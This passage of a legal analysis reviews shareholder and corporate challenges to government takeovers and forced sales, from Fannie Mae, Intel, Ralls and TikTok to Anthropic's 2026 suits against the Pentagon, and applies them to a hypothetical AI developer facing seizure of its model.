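Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them. Congress created both companies, but in 2008 they had private shareholders. A law passed that July set up a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and let it put either company into conservatorship. A conservator takes over management of a troubled company, in principle to restore it to health.

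Treasury Secretary Paulson made clear to both boards that the government would act with or without them, and on 6 September they consented. The statute made consent an easy choice, because it listed a board's consent as a sufficient ground for conservatorship and protected directors who consented in good faith from shareholder suits over that decision. It also gave each company 30 days to ask a court to remove the conservator, but neither did. Once appointed conservator, the agency acquired all the rights of the directors, officers and shareholders in relation to the company and its assets, under a provision known as the succession clause.

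The Treasury promised to cover Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's losses. In exchange it received senior preferred shares, which are paid before all other shares, and warrants to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock for almost nothing. The preferred shares paid an annual dividend of 10 percent of the amount the companies had drawn from the Treasury. By 2012 they had drawn about $187 billion and owed nearly $19 billion a year in dividends, which they sometimes paid by borrowing more from the Treasury.

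In August 2012 the agency and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend with a "net worth sweep", which required each company to hand over its entire net worth above a small reserve every quarter. Officials said this ended the circular borrowing. Shareholders pointed out that it came just as the companies were becoming profitable again. In 2013 alone the two companies paid the Treasury about $130 billion. By the end of 2016 they had paid at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old formula, and none of that money reduced the amount they had originally drawn.

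### Why the constitutional claims failed

The 2008 law bars courts from taking any action to "restrain or affect" the agency's exercise of its powers as conservator. A shareholder who wanted an injunction therefore had to show that the sweep was outside those powers. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the sweep was within them. The statute allows the conservator to act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency", and the Court took the agency's interests to include those of the public. The agency could reasonably have believed that the sweep protected the mortgage market, even if it was bad for the companies.

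The shareholders also argued that the agency's structure was unconstitutional because the president could dismiss its director only for cause. The Court agreed, and held that the succession clause did not bar this claim because the right not to be governed by an unconstitutional agency was the shareholders' own. But the Court did not cancel the sweep. The officials who adopted it had been properly appointed, so the shareholders had to prove that the limit on dismissal had harmed them. They produced a letter in which Donald Trump wrote that he would have fired the director and released the companies from conservatorship. In 2023 the appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the letter was not enough.

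Other shareholders sought compensation for a taking. In *Fairholme Funds v. United States* (2022), the Federal Circuit rejected their claims for much the same reason as Starr's. The sweep had taken money from the companies, so the claim belonged to the companies. The court also found no taking, because a regulator had been able to put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship since 1992, and a company in conservatorship has lost the right to exclude the government from its property. After *Collins*, a claim of illegal exaction could not succeed either, because the Supreme Court had found that the sweep was authorised.

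In a companion case, *Washington Federal v. United States*, shareholders challenged the conservatorships themselves and said that officials had coerced the boards into consenting. The Federal Circuit held that this claim also belonged to the companies, which by then were controlled by the agency the shareholders were complaining about.

### The 2023 verdict

One group of shareholders won in August 2023, when a federal jury in Washington awarded $612.4 million to holders of the companies' ordinary preferred shares and of Freddie Mac's common stock. An earlier jury had deadlocked. The shareholders argued that the sweep broke the implied promise of good faith and fair dealing that is part of every contract under Delaware and Virginia law, including the one between a company and its shareholders.

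This claim avoided each of the obstacles that had defeated the others:

- The contract was with the shareholders, so the right to sue on it was theirs, and neither standing nor the succession clause got in the way.
- They asked for damages, which do not stop a conservator from doing anything. An appeals court had ruled in 2017 that the statutory bar left such claims alone.
- They did not have to prove that the agency lacked authority. An official can have every power to do something under federal law and still break a promise by doing it.

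The jury had to decide whether the sweep violated what shareholders could reasonably have expected when they bought their shares. Most would have expected a conservator to put the Treasury first in an emergency, but fewer would have foreseen it giving the Treasury all the profits forever.

The claim succeeded because it covered the shareholders' own loss, and the award was small for the same reason. Their lawyers measured that loss by how far the shares fell on the day of the announcement. They asked for $1.6 billion and got less than half. The award is about half of 1 percent of the extra $124 billion, and the companies, not the Treasury, have to pay it. The judge later refused to overturn the verdict, but the verdict did not undo the sweep.

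Contract law would similarly help an AI developer's investors if a conservator cancelled the rights attached to their shares, but it would not get the company back.

### Intel's grants become the government's shares

After 2008 the government generally took shares in companies only to rescue them, under laws Congress had passed for that purpose, and sold the shares when the crisis ended. The Trump administration's stakes do not follow this pattern. The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump's industrial agenda* counts more than 20 deals worth over $50 billion in total, including stakes in companies that make semiconductors, rare earth metals and rocket motors.

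Intel is the best documented of them, because of a lawsuit by a shareholder, Richard Paisner. The company had been the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act of 2022, which pays firms to make semiconductors in the United States. According to Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department agreed in November 2024 to give Intel up to $7.8 billion as it completed stages of its new factories. Intel's finance chief called the agreement "ironclad". The company had also been awarded up to $3 billion to make chips for the military. By June 2025 it had received $2.2 billion and had asked for another $850 million that it said it had earned.

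On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump said afterwards that he had suggested the United States should get 10 percent of Intel and that Tan had replied, "I would consider that."

On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, telephoned Intel's finance chief. Company documents unsealed in June 2026 record him warning Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He said the president expected to announce a deal that Friday. He also said the board could refuse, but he could not predict the consequences, and the directors should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration". The Cable reports that the board first heard of the demand on 20 August and approved it two days later, allegedly without a legal opinion on whether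 it was lawful. According to a Los Angeles Times opinion column, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), the directors had wanted to renegotiate some terms.

Intel issued 433.3 million shares, 9.9 percent of its stock. It also gave the government a warrant for another 4.9 percent at $20 a share, which the government can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business before late August 2030. In return, the government released $8.9 billion it had already awarded. The government also promised to vote its shares as Intel's board recommended, with limited exceptions.

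### Is there a statute behind the stakes?

The Commerce Department says the CHIPS Act lets it make agreements on whatever terms the secretary considers appropriate. Paisner says the Act provides for grants and loan guarantees, and that only Congress can make the government part-owner of a public company. Judge Wheeler accepted a very similar argument about the Federal Reserve's power to lend. The appeals court set aside his judgment, which therefore binds no court, but did not reject his reading of the statute. The tariff ruling of 2026 also helps Paisner, because six justices refused to find a separate and far-reaching power in general wording.

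The government could still win. According to Lawfare, the deal may violate the spirit of the CHIPS Act but probably complies with its letter, since nothing in the Act forbids the department to ask for shares. In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment requiring the department to take warrants or equity from companies that received grants, but the Senate never adopted it. Paisner could cite that as evidence that Congress did not want the government to own shares, but the government can reply that declining to require equity is not the same as prohibiting it.

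The legal basis for the Pentagon's stakes looks weaker. The Pentagon has bought 15 percent of the mining company MP Materials for $400 million and announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris, among others. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) concludes that these purchases are probably unlawful. The White House asked Congress to include an express power to buy equity in the 2026 defence bill, but did not get it. The Pentagon has pointed instead to a section of the Defense Production Act that allows the president to "make provision" for buying industrial resources and developing production. To use that section, the president must find a shortfall that industry will not fix in time, notify Congress, and get its authorisation for spending above $50 million. He can waive some of these requirements to avert a shortage, but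 no finding, notice or waiver has been made public.

The Pentagon has also cited a fund for strengthening the defence industry. In December 2025 Congress listed the forms that payments from the fund may take, and buying shares was not one of them. The Pentagon's best answer is that Congress had earlier appropriated billions of dollars to the fund for "investments". A court would normally read that word in light of the statute governing the fund, so it is a weak basis for owning a company. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would let a different Pentagon office buy equity and would forbid the use of this fund.

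None of this matters in court until somebody with standing sues. The companies have little reason to, since they have the money and usually a higher share price. Press thinks a competitor might be able to sue when the Pentagon buys from a company it partly owns, because federal law requires fair competition for contracts and lets losing bidders challenge an award. The competitor could argue that an agency with a financial interest in one bidder cannot judge the bids impartially. Nobody has tried this yet, and it would help the rivals of a company that has sold shares to the government more than the company itself.

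### Paisner's suit

Paisner sued Intel's directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 5 March 2026. He wants the court to declare the agreement void, cancel the government's shares and make the directors pay damages. His main claims are derivative, brought on Intel's behalf, so he avoids what the Federal Circuit saw as Starr's mistake of suing in its own name over AIG's losses.

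Paisner also avoided asking Intel's board to sue. A shareholder who asks and is refused can do little more than challenge the way the board refused, as Starr discovered. Paisner argues that asking would have been futile. Eleven of the twelve current directors were on the board in August 2025. He says they feared the president would attack them as he had attacked Tan, and that they gained personally from the government's promise to vote with them, because it makes them harder to remove.

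To show that the agreement was extorted, he has to prove that the threats were serious. But the more serious they were, the more sensible the directors' decision to give in looks, and Delaware courts seldom punish directors for a sensible decision that turned out to be costly. He answers that the directors were protecting themselves, not the company. The speed of the approval and the lack of a legal opinion support this claim. The voting promise supports it less, since most shareholders would worry more about a government that voted its shares as it pleased.

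He also claims that Intel got nothing of value, because the government only paid what it already owed. Trump's boast that he had "paid ZERO" for the shares supports this claim. But by June 2025 Intel had received or claimed only about two-fifths of its $7.8 billion factory grant. It still had to earn the rest, and it had delayed its Ohio factory. The new agreement released Intel from most of its obligations under the grant and gave it the money early. A court could well find that these terms had some value, though perhaps not as much as a tenth of the company.

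It is also hard to show that shareholders lost money. The government's stake was worth about $11 billion when Trump announced the deal and $27.1 billion in early December 2026, after reaching $61.7 billion in June. Under Judge Wheeler's method, a court would ask how Intel would have done without the deal. Unlike AIG, Intel was not about to go bankrupt, and it could have sued for the grant, so the answer is less likely to be zero. Paisner's request to cancel the shares may be worth more to him than damages, because he would not have to prove what would have happened without the deal.

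Intel and the Commerce Department have both asked the court to dismiss the case. Intel's lawyers say the company negotiated a mutually beneficial agreement, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. The department also had the case moved to federal court in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports. No judge had ruled on the legality of the stake by late November, when Stan (2026) reported in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* that a hearing was scheduled for 10 December 2026.

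### When consent under threat is not consent

The argument for examining why a company signed is that officials could otherwise get around limits on what the government may take by threatening the owner. Truman could not lawfully seize the steel mills. If a signature settled the matter, he could have threatened the companies with tax audits and cancelled contracts until they signed the mills over, and no court could have objected.

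Courts have reason to be careful with this argument, because nearly everyone who bargains with a government is under some pressure. A company could also take the money and later claim coercion if the deal went badly. To escape a contract with the government on grounds of duress, a party generally has to show that it accepted the terms involuntarily, that it had no reasonable alternative, and that the government's own wrongful acts put it in that position.

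AIG would have struggled to show duress, since its own trades had ruined it. The government threatened Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with something the statute probably allowed, and threatening to use a lawful power is not usually duress. Intel has a better case that the government caused its difficulties, because the government was holding back the money. But Intel could have refused and sued for its grant in the Court of Federal Claims, and a judge might ask why a company with an "ironclad" agreement did not try. Intel could reply that a lawsuit would have taken years and would have done nothing about a president who wanted its chief executive gone.

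Duress also makes a contract only voidable, which means the victim can cancel it but must do so promptly. Courts treat a victim that keeps the benefits as having accepted the deal, and Intel has kept the money and defends the agreement in court. This explains why Paisner relies heavily on illegality. If no law allowed the government to acquire the shares, the agreement was void from the start, whether or not Intel signed it willingly.

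*Suwannee Steamship Co. v. United States* (1960) supports this approach. A company had paid a federal agency for permission to transfer a ship abroad. The agency had no power to charge for it, and the Court of Claims ordered a refund even though the company had agreed to pay. Intel could bring such a claim itself until August 2031, when the six-year limit runs out. Its present directors are unlikely to, but a later board might, particularly under a different president.

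An AI developer would be in the strongest position if it refused and let the government act, because then nobody could say that it had agreed. If refusing would do it too much harm, it should at least object in writing when it signs. George Sheetz, a Californian who wanted to put a prefabricated house on his land, paid the county's $23,420 traffic fee under protest and then sued to get it back. In 2024 the Supreme Court let his constitutional claim go forward. A protest would not protect a developer that accepted the deal's benefits for years, and its directors would still have to be willing to sue. If they had consented to a conservator in the meantime, they could no longer decide whether to sue.

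## Ralls and TikTok: firms ordered to sell on national security grounds

AIG and Intel accepted the government's terms, but Ralls, which owned wind farm projects in Oregon, and the video app TikTok went to court. In both cases the government relied on a statute to demand a sale because the owners were Chinese. No judge in either case rejected the government's view that the owners were a threat. Ralls won the right to see some of the evidence. TikTok lost on every claim but was still operating in the United States a year later.

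### The wind farms

In March 2012 Ralls bought four small companies that held the permits, land rights and power contracts for wind farms in north-central Oregon. Ralls was incorporated in Delaware, but its two owners were Chinese nationals who worked for the Sany Group, a Chinese machinery maker. Ralls wanted sites where American buyers could see Sany's turbines running. According to Henderson's opinion in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), three of the sites were within seven miles of restricted airspace where the US Navy trains, and the fourth was inside it. Ralls moved the fourth wind farm when the Navy asked, but the new site was still inside the restricted area.

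The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of senior officials chaired by the treasury secretary, reviews deals that could give foreigners control of an American business. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act. A buyer can ask for clearance before closing a deal. Ralls closed its deal without asking, and notified the committee in June only after learning that the Defense Department would otherwise start a review.

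Ralls answered questions and gave a presentation, but said the committee never told it what the concern was. In July the committee ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the land. A week later it also barred Ralls from selling until the company had removed everything from the sites, including the concrete foundations. On 28 September President Obama prohibited the purchase and gave Ralls 90 days to dispose of the companies. His order cited "credible evidence" that Ralls might threaten national security, but did not describe any. The government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines were near the airspace.

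### The president's judgment and the process behind it

Ralls argued that the committee and the president had exceeded their powers, treated it worse than other turbine owners and denied it due process. Section 721 provides that the president's actions and findings "shall not be subject to judicial review". A district judge held that this barred the first two claims against the president's order, and Ralls did not appeal their dismissal.

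The government argued that the same words barred the due process claim. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in July 2014. Courts read a statute as barring constitutional claims only if there is clear and convincing evidence that Congress intended it to. The court reasoned that Section 721's bar on judicial review covers the president's final decision to block a deal but does not mention the procedure leading to it. Judges could therefore decide whether Ralls had a fair chance to rebut the claim that its wind farms endangered the Navy, but not whether that claim was true.

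The district judge had also found that Ralls had no protected property because it had bought the companies knowing that a president might undo the purchase. The appeals court rejected this too. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, advance notice of the rules defeated the company's claim for compensation. An AI developer that trained a model after Congress had passed a capability trigger might therefore lose much of its takings claim but still have a right to be heard before officials acted.

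The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014) called the ruling the first by an appeals court to require the government to disclose any of its evidence in such a review. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2014) understood it to mean that a foreign buyer should be able to see and rebut the unclassified evidence before the government blocks a deal. Ralls could not demand classified material, however, and the law firm Morgan Lewis noted that executive privilege might also protect some unclassified material.

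### What Ralls got

The case went back to the district judge, who told the committee to hand over its unclassified evidence, consider Ralls's response and make a new recommendation. The president's order stayed in force in the meantime. The law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* reports that the judge also refused to let Ralls sell its interest for $50,000, and puts the value of the assets at $6 million. The government produced documents in November 2014 but did not change its mind about the sale.

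Both sides dropped their lawsuits a year later. Ralls still had to give up the projects, in which Sany had invested around $13 million, according to *Sany settles dispute with US govt* (Yang, Wen and Feng, 2015). But Ralls could sell them to a buyer it had chosen, whom *CFIUS* (Martin, 2015) names as Dr. Xieuxin Tang. The government had previously objected to this buyer, according to *Chinese company challenges Obama administration in American way* (Xinhua, 2015).

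That was little to gain from three years of litigation, but choosing its buyer could be worth a lot to an AI developer. If officials wanted the developer's models to go to a particular rival, the developer might use a procedural win to bargain for an open sale and get a far better price.

### TikTok before and after Congress acted

President Trump first tried to separate TikTok from its parent company, ByteDance, in 2020. He used IEEPA, an emergency-powers law, to prohibit dealings with ByteDance, but federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect because IEEPA did not authorise them. He also ordered ByteDance to sell the assets behind the American app. ByteDance sued, and in February 2021 the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold so that the Biden administration could negotiate.

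The two sides exchanged scores of drafts. TikTok offered to have the software company Oracle inspect its source code and to let the government temporarily shut down the app in some circumstances. Officials rejected the offer because they could not monitor whether ByteDance was keeping its promises.

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The Act bars companies such as app stores from distributing, maintaining or updating an app that a foreign adversary controls. The ban does not apply if the owner completes a sale that ends that control, and the new owner may not cooperate with the old one in running the recommendation algorithm.

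Congress named TikTok and ByteDance in the Act and gave them 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to complete a sale. The president can add other large apps controlled by foreign adversaries if he finds that they pose a significant threat to national security, but he must first give public notice and report to Congress.

### How closely the courts examined the law

TikTok's main argument was that the Act violated the First Amendment. Whether such a claim succeeds often depends on how demanding a test the judges apply. Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for a law that targets speech because of its content, the government must have a compelling interest and tailor the law narrowly to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

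The D.C. Circuit upheld the Act in 2024, even assuming that strict scrutiny applied. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), but under intermediate scrutiny. The Court doubted that a rule about who controls a company regulates speech, and TikTok could not name a case in which the Court had treated such a rule as regulating speech. But nobody disputed that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible, so the Act would in effect ban an app with 170 million American users. The Court therefore assumed that the First Amendment applied.

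The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to meet than strict scrutiny, because the government wanted to stop China from collecting data about TikTok's American users, whatever they watched or posted. TikTok could not have escaped the Act by changing its videos. The government also wanted to prevent China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw, an aim that was harder to separate from content. The Court avoided that problem by finding that Congress would have passed the Act over data collection alone.

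Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious doubts that the Act was content-neutral. He also thought that what the government called covert manipulation could be called editorial discretion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held outright that the First Amendment applied. The Court ruled one week after oral argument and stressed that its decision was narrow. It wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry.

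### Predictions about harm

TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying because China had better ways to get the same information. The Court answered that judges owe "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", since legislators often have to act on forecasts they cannot fully prove. Congress needed only to draw a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. It had evidence that China had spent years gathering data on Americans and that Chinese law could require ByteDance to hand over its data.

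The D.C. Circuit had gone further, accepting the government's prediction that China would manipulate TikTok's content in the United States even though the government admitted it had no specific intelligence of China doing so. The judges relied partly on evidence that ByteDance had censored content in other countries in response to Chinese demands. They also refused to hold a trial on whether TikTok's proposed security agreement would have worked. TikTok presented this as a dispute about facts, but the judges thought it was about how much risk to accept, which was for the elected branches to decide.

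A developer that objected to a takeover because its model had never been used in an attack would get much the same answer. It would do better to contest whether the model can do what officials claim, because experts can test whether a model is able to break into a particular control system. A court would probably defer to Congress on whether someone will eventually use the model to do so, which experts cannot test.

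### A law that names one company

TikTok also argued that the Act was a bill of attainder, a law by which a legislature punishes a particular person without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws. The D.C. Circuit assumed that this prohibition protects companies as well as people, and it accepted that the Act singled out TikTok. It rejected the claim because it did not regard the Act as punishment.

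Judges first compare a law with punishments that legislatures imposed in the past, such as confiscating property or barring someone from a profession. The court thought the Act was more like an ordinary rule about which businesses a company may combine. The Act did not confiscate TikTok, because ByteDance could sell it, and the app could return to the market whenever a sale went through.

Judges also ask whether the burden is so disproportionate to the claimed purpose that the purpose cannot be the real one. The court found that the Act was meant to remove a future risk, not to penalise past conduct. Finally, judges look for unmistakable evidence of an intention to punish in the legislative record, so a few hostile remarks by members of Congress are not enough.

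Steilen (2024), a law professor who filed a brief in the case, argued from the history of colonial attainders that the Act did impose punishment. The Supreme Court never considered the question. It told the parties to focus on the First Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The appeals court's ruling remains the leading one on the question, but the justices could still disagree with it.

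If Congress passed a law requiring Larkfield, the invented developer, to surrender its model weights, with no option to sell and no way to get them back, the law would look more like confiscation than the TikTok Act did. Full compensation would make it look less like punishment. Larkfield's claim that it was being punished would be strongest if the law provided little or no compensation and left alone two competitors with equally capable models.

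In that last situation, Larkfield could also claim a denial of equal protection. In 1988, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the government over a law that burdened a single media owner and had little connection to its supposed purpose. TikTok relied on that case and lost because the government had identified risks specific to TikTok. Larkfield would first have to persuade a court to treat it as a speaker, since courts review ordinary economic laws much less strictly. It could not use the attainder argument against a president who acted alone, because the Bill of Attainder Clause applies only to legislation.

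### The deadline passes

The Supreme Court ruled on 17 January 2025, two days before the Act took effect. *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment* (Fitzhenry, 2025) reported that President Biden, who would have one full day left in office once the Act took effect, had said he would not enforce the deadline. Trump, who had earlier tried to ban TikTok, now wanted to save it. The Free Speech Center notes that he had asked the justices to delay the law and that their opinion did not mention his request. According to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025), TikTok went offline and returned before many users noticed.

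On his first day in office Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days, and renewed that instruction several times. The Act allows a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certifies to Congress that a sale is making progress. A group of investors that included Oracle took over the American business in January 2026, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent.

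The president gave TikTok the year's delay that the courts had refused. A developer might get similar help, but only while it stayed in the president's favour. Because he could start enforcing the law at any time, he would have considerable influence over who bought the company and on what terms.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Congress requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. A listed company cannot get contracts from the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, or certain grants and loans from the Department of Energy, but it does not have to sell anything. Three listed companies obtained court rulings within twelve days in August 2026, and each won at least in part.

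Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings. The Pentagon listed the company in January 2024, then withdrew the listing that October and immediately issued a new one on additional grounds, without first showing Hesai the evidence. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held, in an opinion by Garcia, that this violated due process.

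Damage to a company's reputation triggers a right to be heard only if the company also loses a legal right or is largely shut out of its trade. Hesai qualified because the listing automatically excluded it from government contracts, and it did not have to name a contract it wanted. The Pentagon should have given it notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond in writing before making a final decision. Anthropic would raise a similar complaint about its exclusion from Pentagon work.

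The Pentagon argued that national security justified acting before giving notice. The court required a specific reason why advance notice would do harm in this case, and the Pentagon had none. The Pentagon suggested that companies might hide their ties to China if warned, but Hesai had been on the list for months and already knew that officials were interested in it.

A government seizing model weights could give a much better reason for acting without notice. The court distinguished a 1974 case in which officials had seized a yacht without notice because the owner might have moved, hidden or destroyed it. A developer could copy model weights and send them abroad more easily than an owner could move a yacht. The developer could try to remove that justification by offering to leave a copy with the court and let inspectors watch its servers while it responded.

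Hesai stayed on the list despite winning. The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon without cancelling the 2024 listing, and the Pentagon had already listed the company again in June 2026.

DJI, a drone maker, lost on the same issue four days earlier because its lawyers chose a different argument. They claimed that the listing had largely shut DJI out of its business, which was hard to believe of a company with about 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market. They did not properly argue that the listing excluded DJI from government contracts, so the court would not consider that argument.

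WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies, won the most useful order of the three. On 7 August a district judge barred the Pentagon from enforcing WuXi's listing while the case continued, because all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026). WuXi won this injunction by challenging the facts under the Administrative Procedure Act, while Hesai's constitutional victory gave it another chance to argue its case to the Pentagon.

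TikTok could not have used WuXi's argument, because that Act applies to agencies, not Congress. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress does not have to make findings or compile a record before passing a law. A developer therefore has many more grounds for a challenge if an official decides that its model is dangerous than if Congress does so and names the company in a statute.

### Secret evidence

Evidence about a dangerous AI model would often be classified, since an account of how it broke into a power grid could help others do the same. In the TikTok case, the government gave the judges classified material that the company's lawyers could not see, but both courts relied on the public record alone. Gorsuch welcomed this and wrote that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns, because the other side has no opportunity to show that it is untrue.

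The Pentagon's report on DJI had a section on how the company contributed to the Chinese defence industry, but officials had blacked out everything below the heading. The district judge upheld the finding anyway, using facts from other parts of the report. The appeals court reversed that part of his decision in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), with an opinion by Judge Garcia. It did so because a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave, and nobody outside the government knew what those reasons were.

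The Pentagon could still rely on secret reasons. The statute lets it show classified information to the judge alone, and the appeals court told the district judge that he could read the full report and uphold the finding on that basis. He could also decide whether to give DJI's lawyers some access. A developer would know more about its own model than Ralls knew about the Navy's concerns. If it still had the weights, it could run its own tests and offer the results without seeing the government's test results.

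### An American-owned developer

None of these three statutes would let the government force American owners to sell an AI developer. CFIUS reviews foreign investment, the TikTok Act applies to apps controlled by a foreign adversary, and the Pentagon's list covers Chinese military companies. If a developer had foreign investors, CFIUS might be able to make them give up their stakes, but the other owners would keep theirs.

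Neither the right to notice and a response nor the deference to Congress depends on foreign ownership. An American company could hardly be entitled to less notice or opportunity to respond than Hesai. The Supreme Court took its rule about deferring to Congress's predictions from a 1994 case on American cable television companies, though it also cited a later decision about support for foreign terrorist groups. The government could cite the cable case in defence of almost any law with a capability trigger.

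The free speech ruling is much harder to apply to other cases. The Supreme Court relied on China's power over ByteDance to justify treating TikTok differently from other platforms. The D.C. Circuit pointed to a long history of limits on foreign ownership of radio stations and airlines. It also reasoned that the Act served the First Amendment by stopping a foreign government from controlling what Americans saw. In the same passage, it wrote that the First Amendment forbids the American government from exercising comparable control over a social media company in the United States.

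A developer could quote that passage if officials tried to run its company. The passage would help less if they ordered a sale to another private owner. The D.C. Circuit preferred a sale over TikTok's proposed agreement, partly because the agreement would have involved officials in the daily operations of a major communications platform. The government would reply that it wanted control of the model's hacking abilities and did not care about the views expressed in its output. A court that believed this would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did in TikTok's case.

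The government would still have to explain why it needed a takeover. Gorsuch accepted the drastic remedy in the TikTok case partly because officials had spent years negotiating over alternatives and had found them inadequate. A president who seized a developer within days of a laboratory's finding could not show a judge a similar record of negotiation.

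## Anthropic against the Department of War, 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. The US government did not seize Anthropic or order its owners to sell, and the company kept its model weights, its managers and most of its customers. The government was also acting partly as a buyer, and buyers have wide freedom to stop buying from a supplier, so some of what the courts said about choosing suppliers would not apply to a takeover.

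The two lawsuits that followed are still the closest test of whether a frontier developer can resist the state in court. Officials wanted control over what a model could be used for, said national security required it, and threatened heavy penalties if the company refused. Anthropic made most of the arguments a firm facing a takeover would make, except a claim for compensation. Courts in San Francisco and Washington then ruled on largely the same events within a month of each other and reached opposite results.

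### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

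Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and had no technical way to enforce the policy on the Pentagon's systems.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in emails that he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance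 that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Amodei made similar arguments in a long essay in January and a New York Times interview in February. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk as an alternative to using the Defense Production Act. Amodei replied in a public statement on the 26th that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

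### Two posts and two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments like the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no business that dealt with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling".

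The paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the designations on the 3rd, and Anthropic received notice on the 4th. Hegseth used two statutes, which left the company with four measures to challenge:

| Measure | What it did | Where Anthropic challenged it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Federal district court, San Francisco |
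| Hegseth's post | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic and ordered the designation | Federal district court, San Francisco |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal district court, San Francisco |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work | D.C. Circuit, Washington |

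Section 3252 originated in a defence bill in 2010, when Congress was worried that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack through their suppliers. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company that receives notice of an exclusion under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit directly (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to file cases in two courts, and it filed both on 9 March.

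By then federal agencies were already ending their use of Claude, and defence contractors were reviewing theirs. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Retaliation for speech

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against both posts and the § 3252 designation. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, so her order remained in force until she gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. The order restored the position before 27 February, when the Pentagon could drop a supplier under the ordinary rules, so it did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

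Anthropic's main constitutional claim was retaliation. Under the First Amendment, officials may not punish someone for protected speech, even with a measure they could lawfully have taken for another reason. The plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government can still escape liability by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

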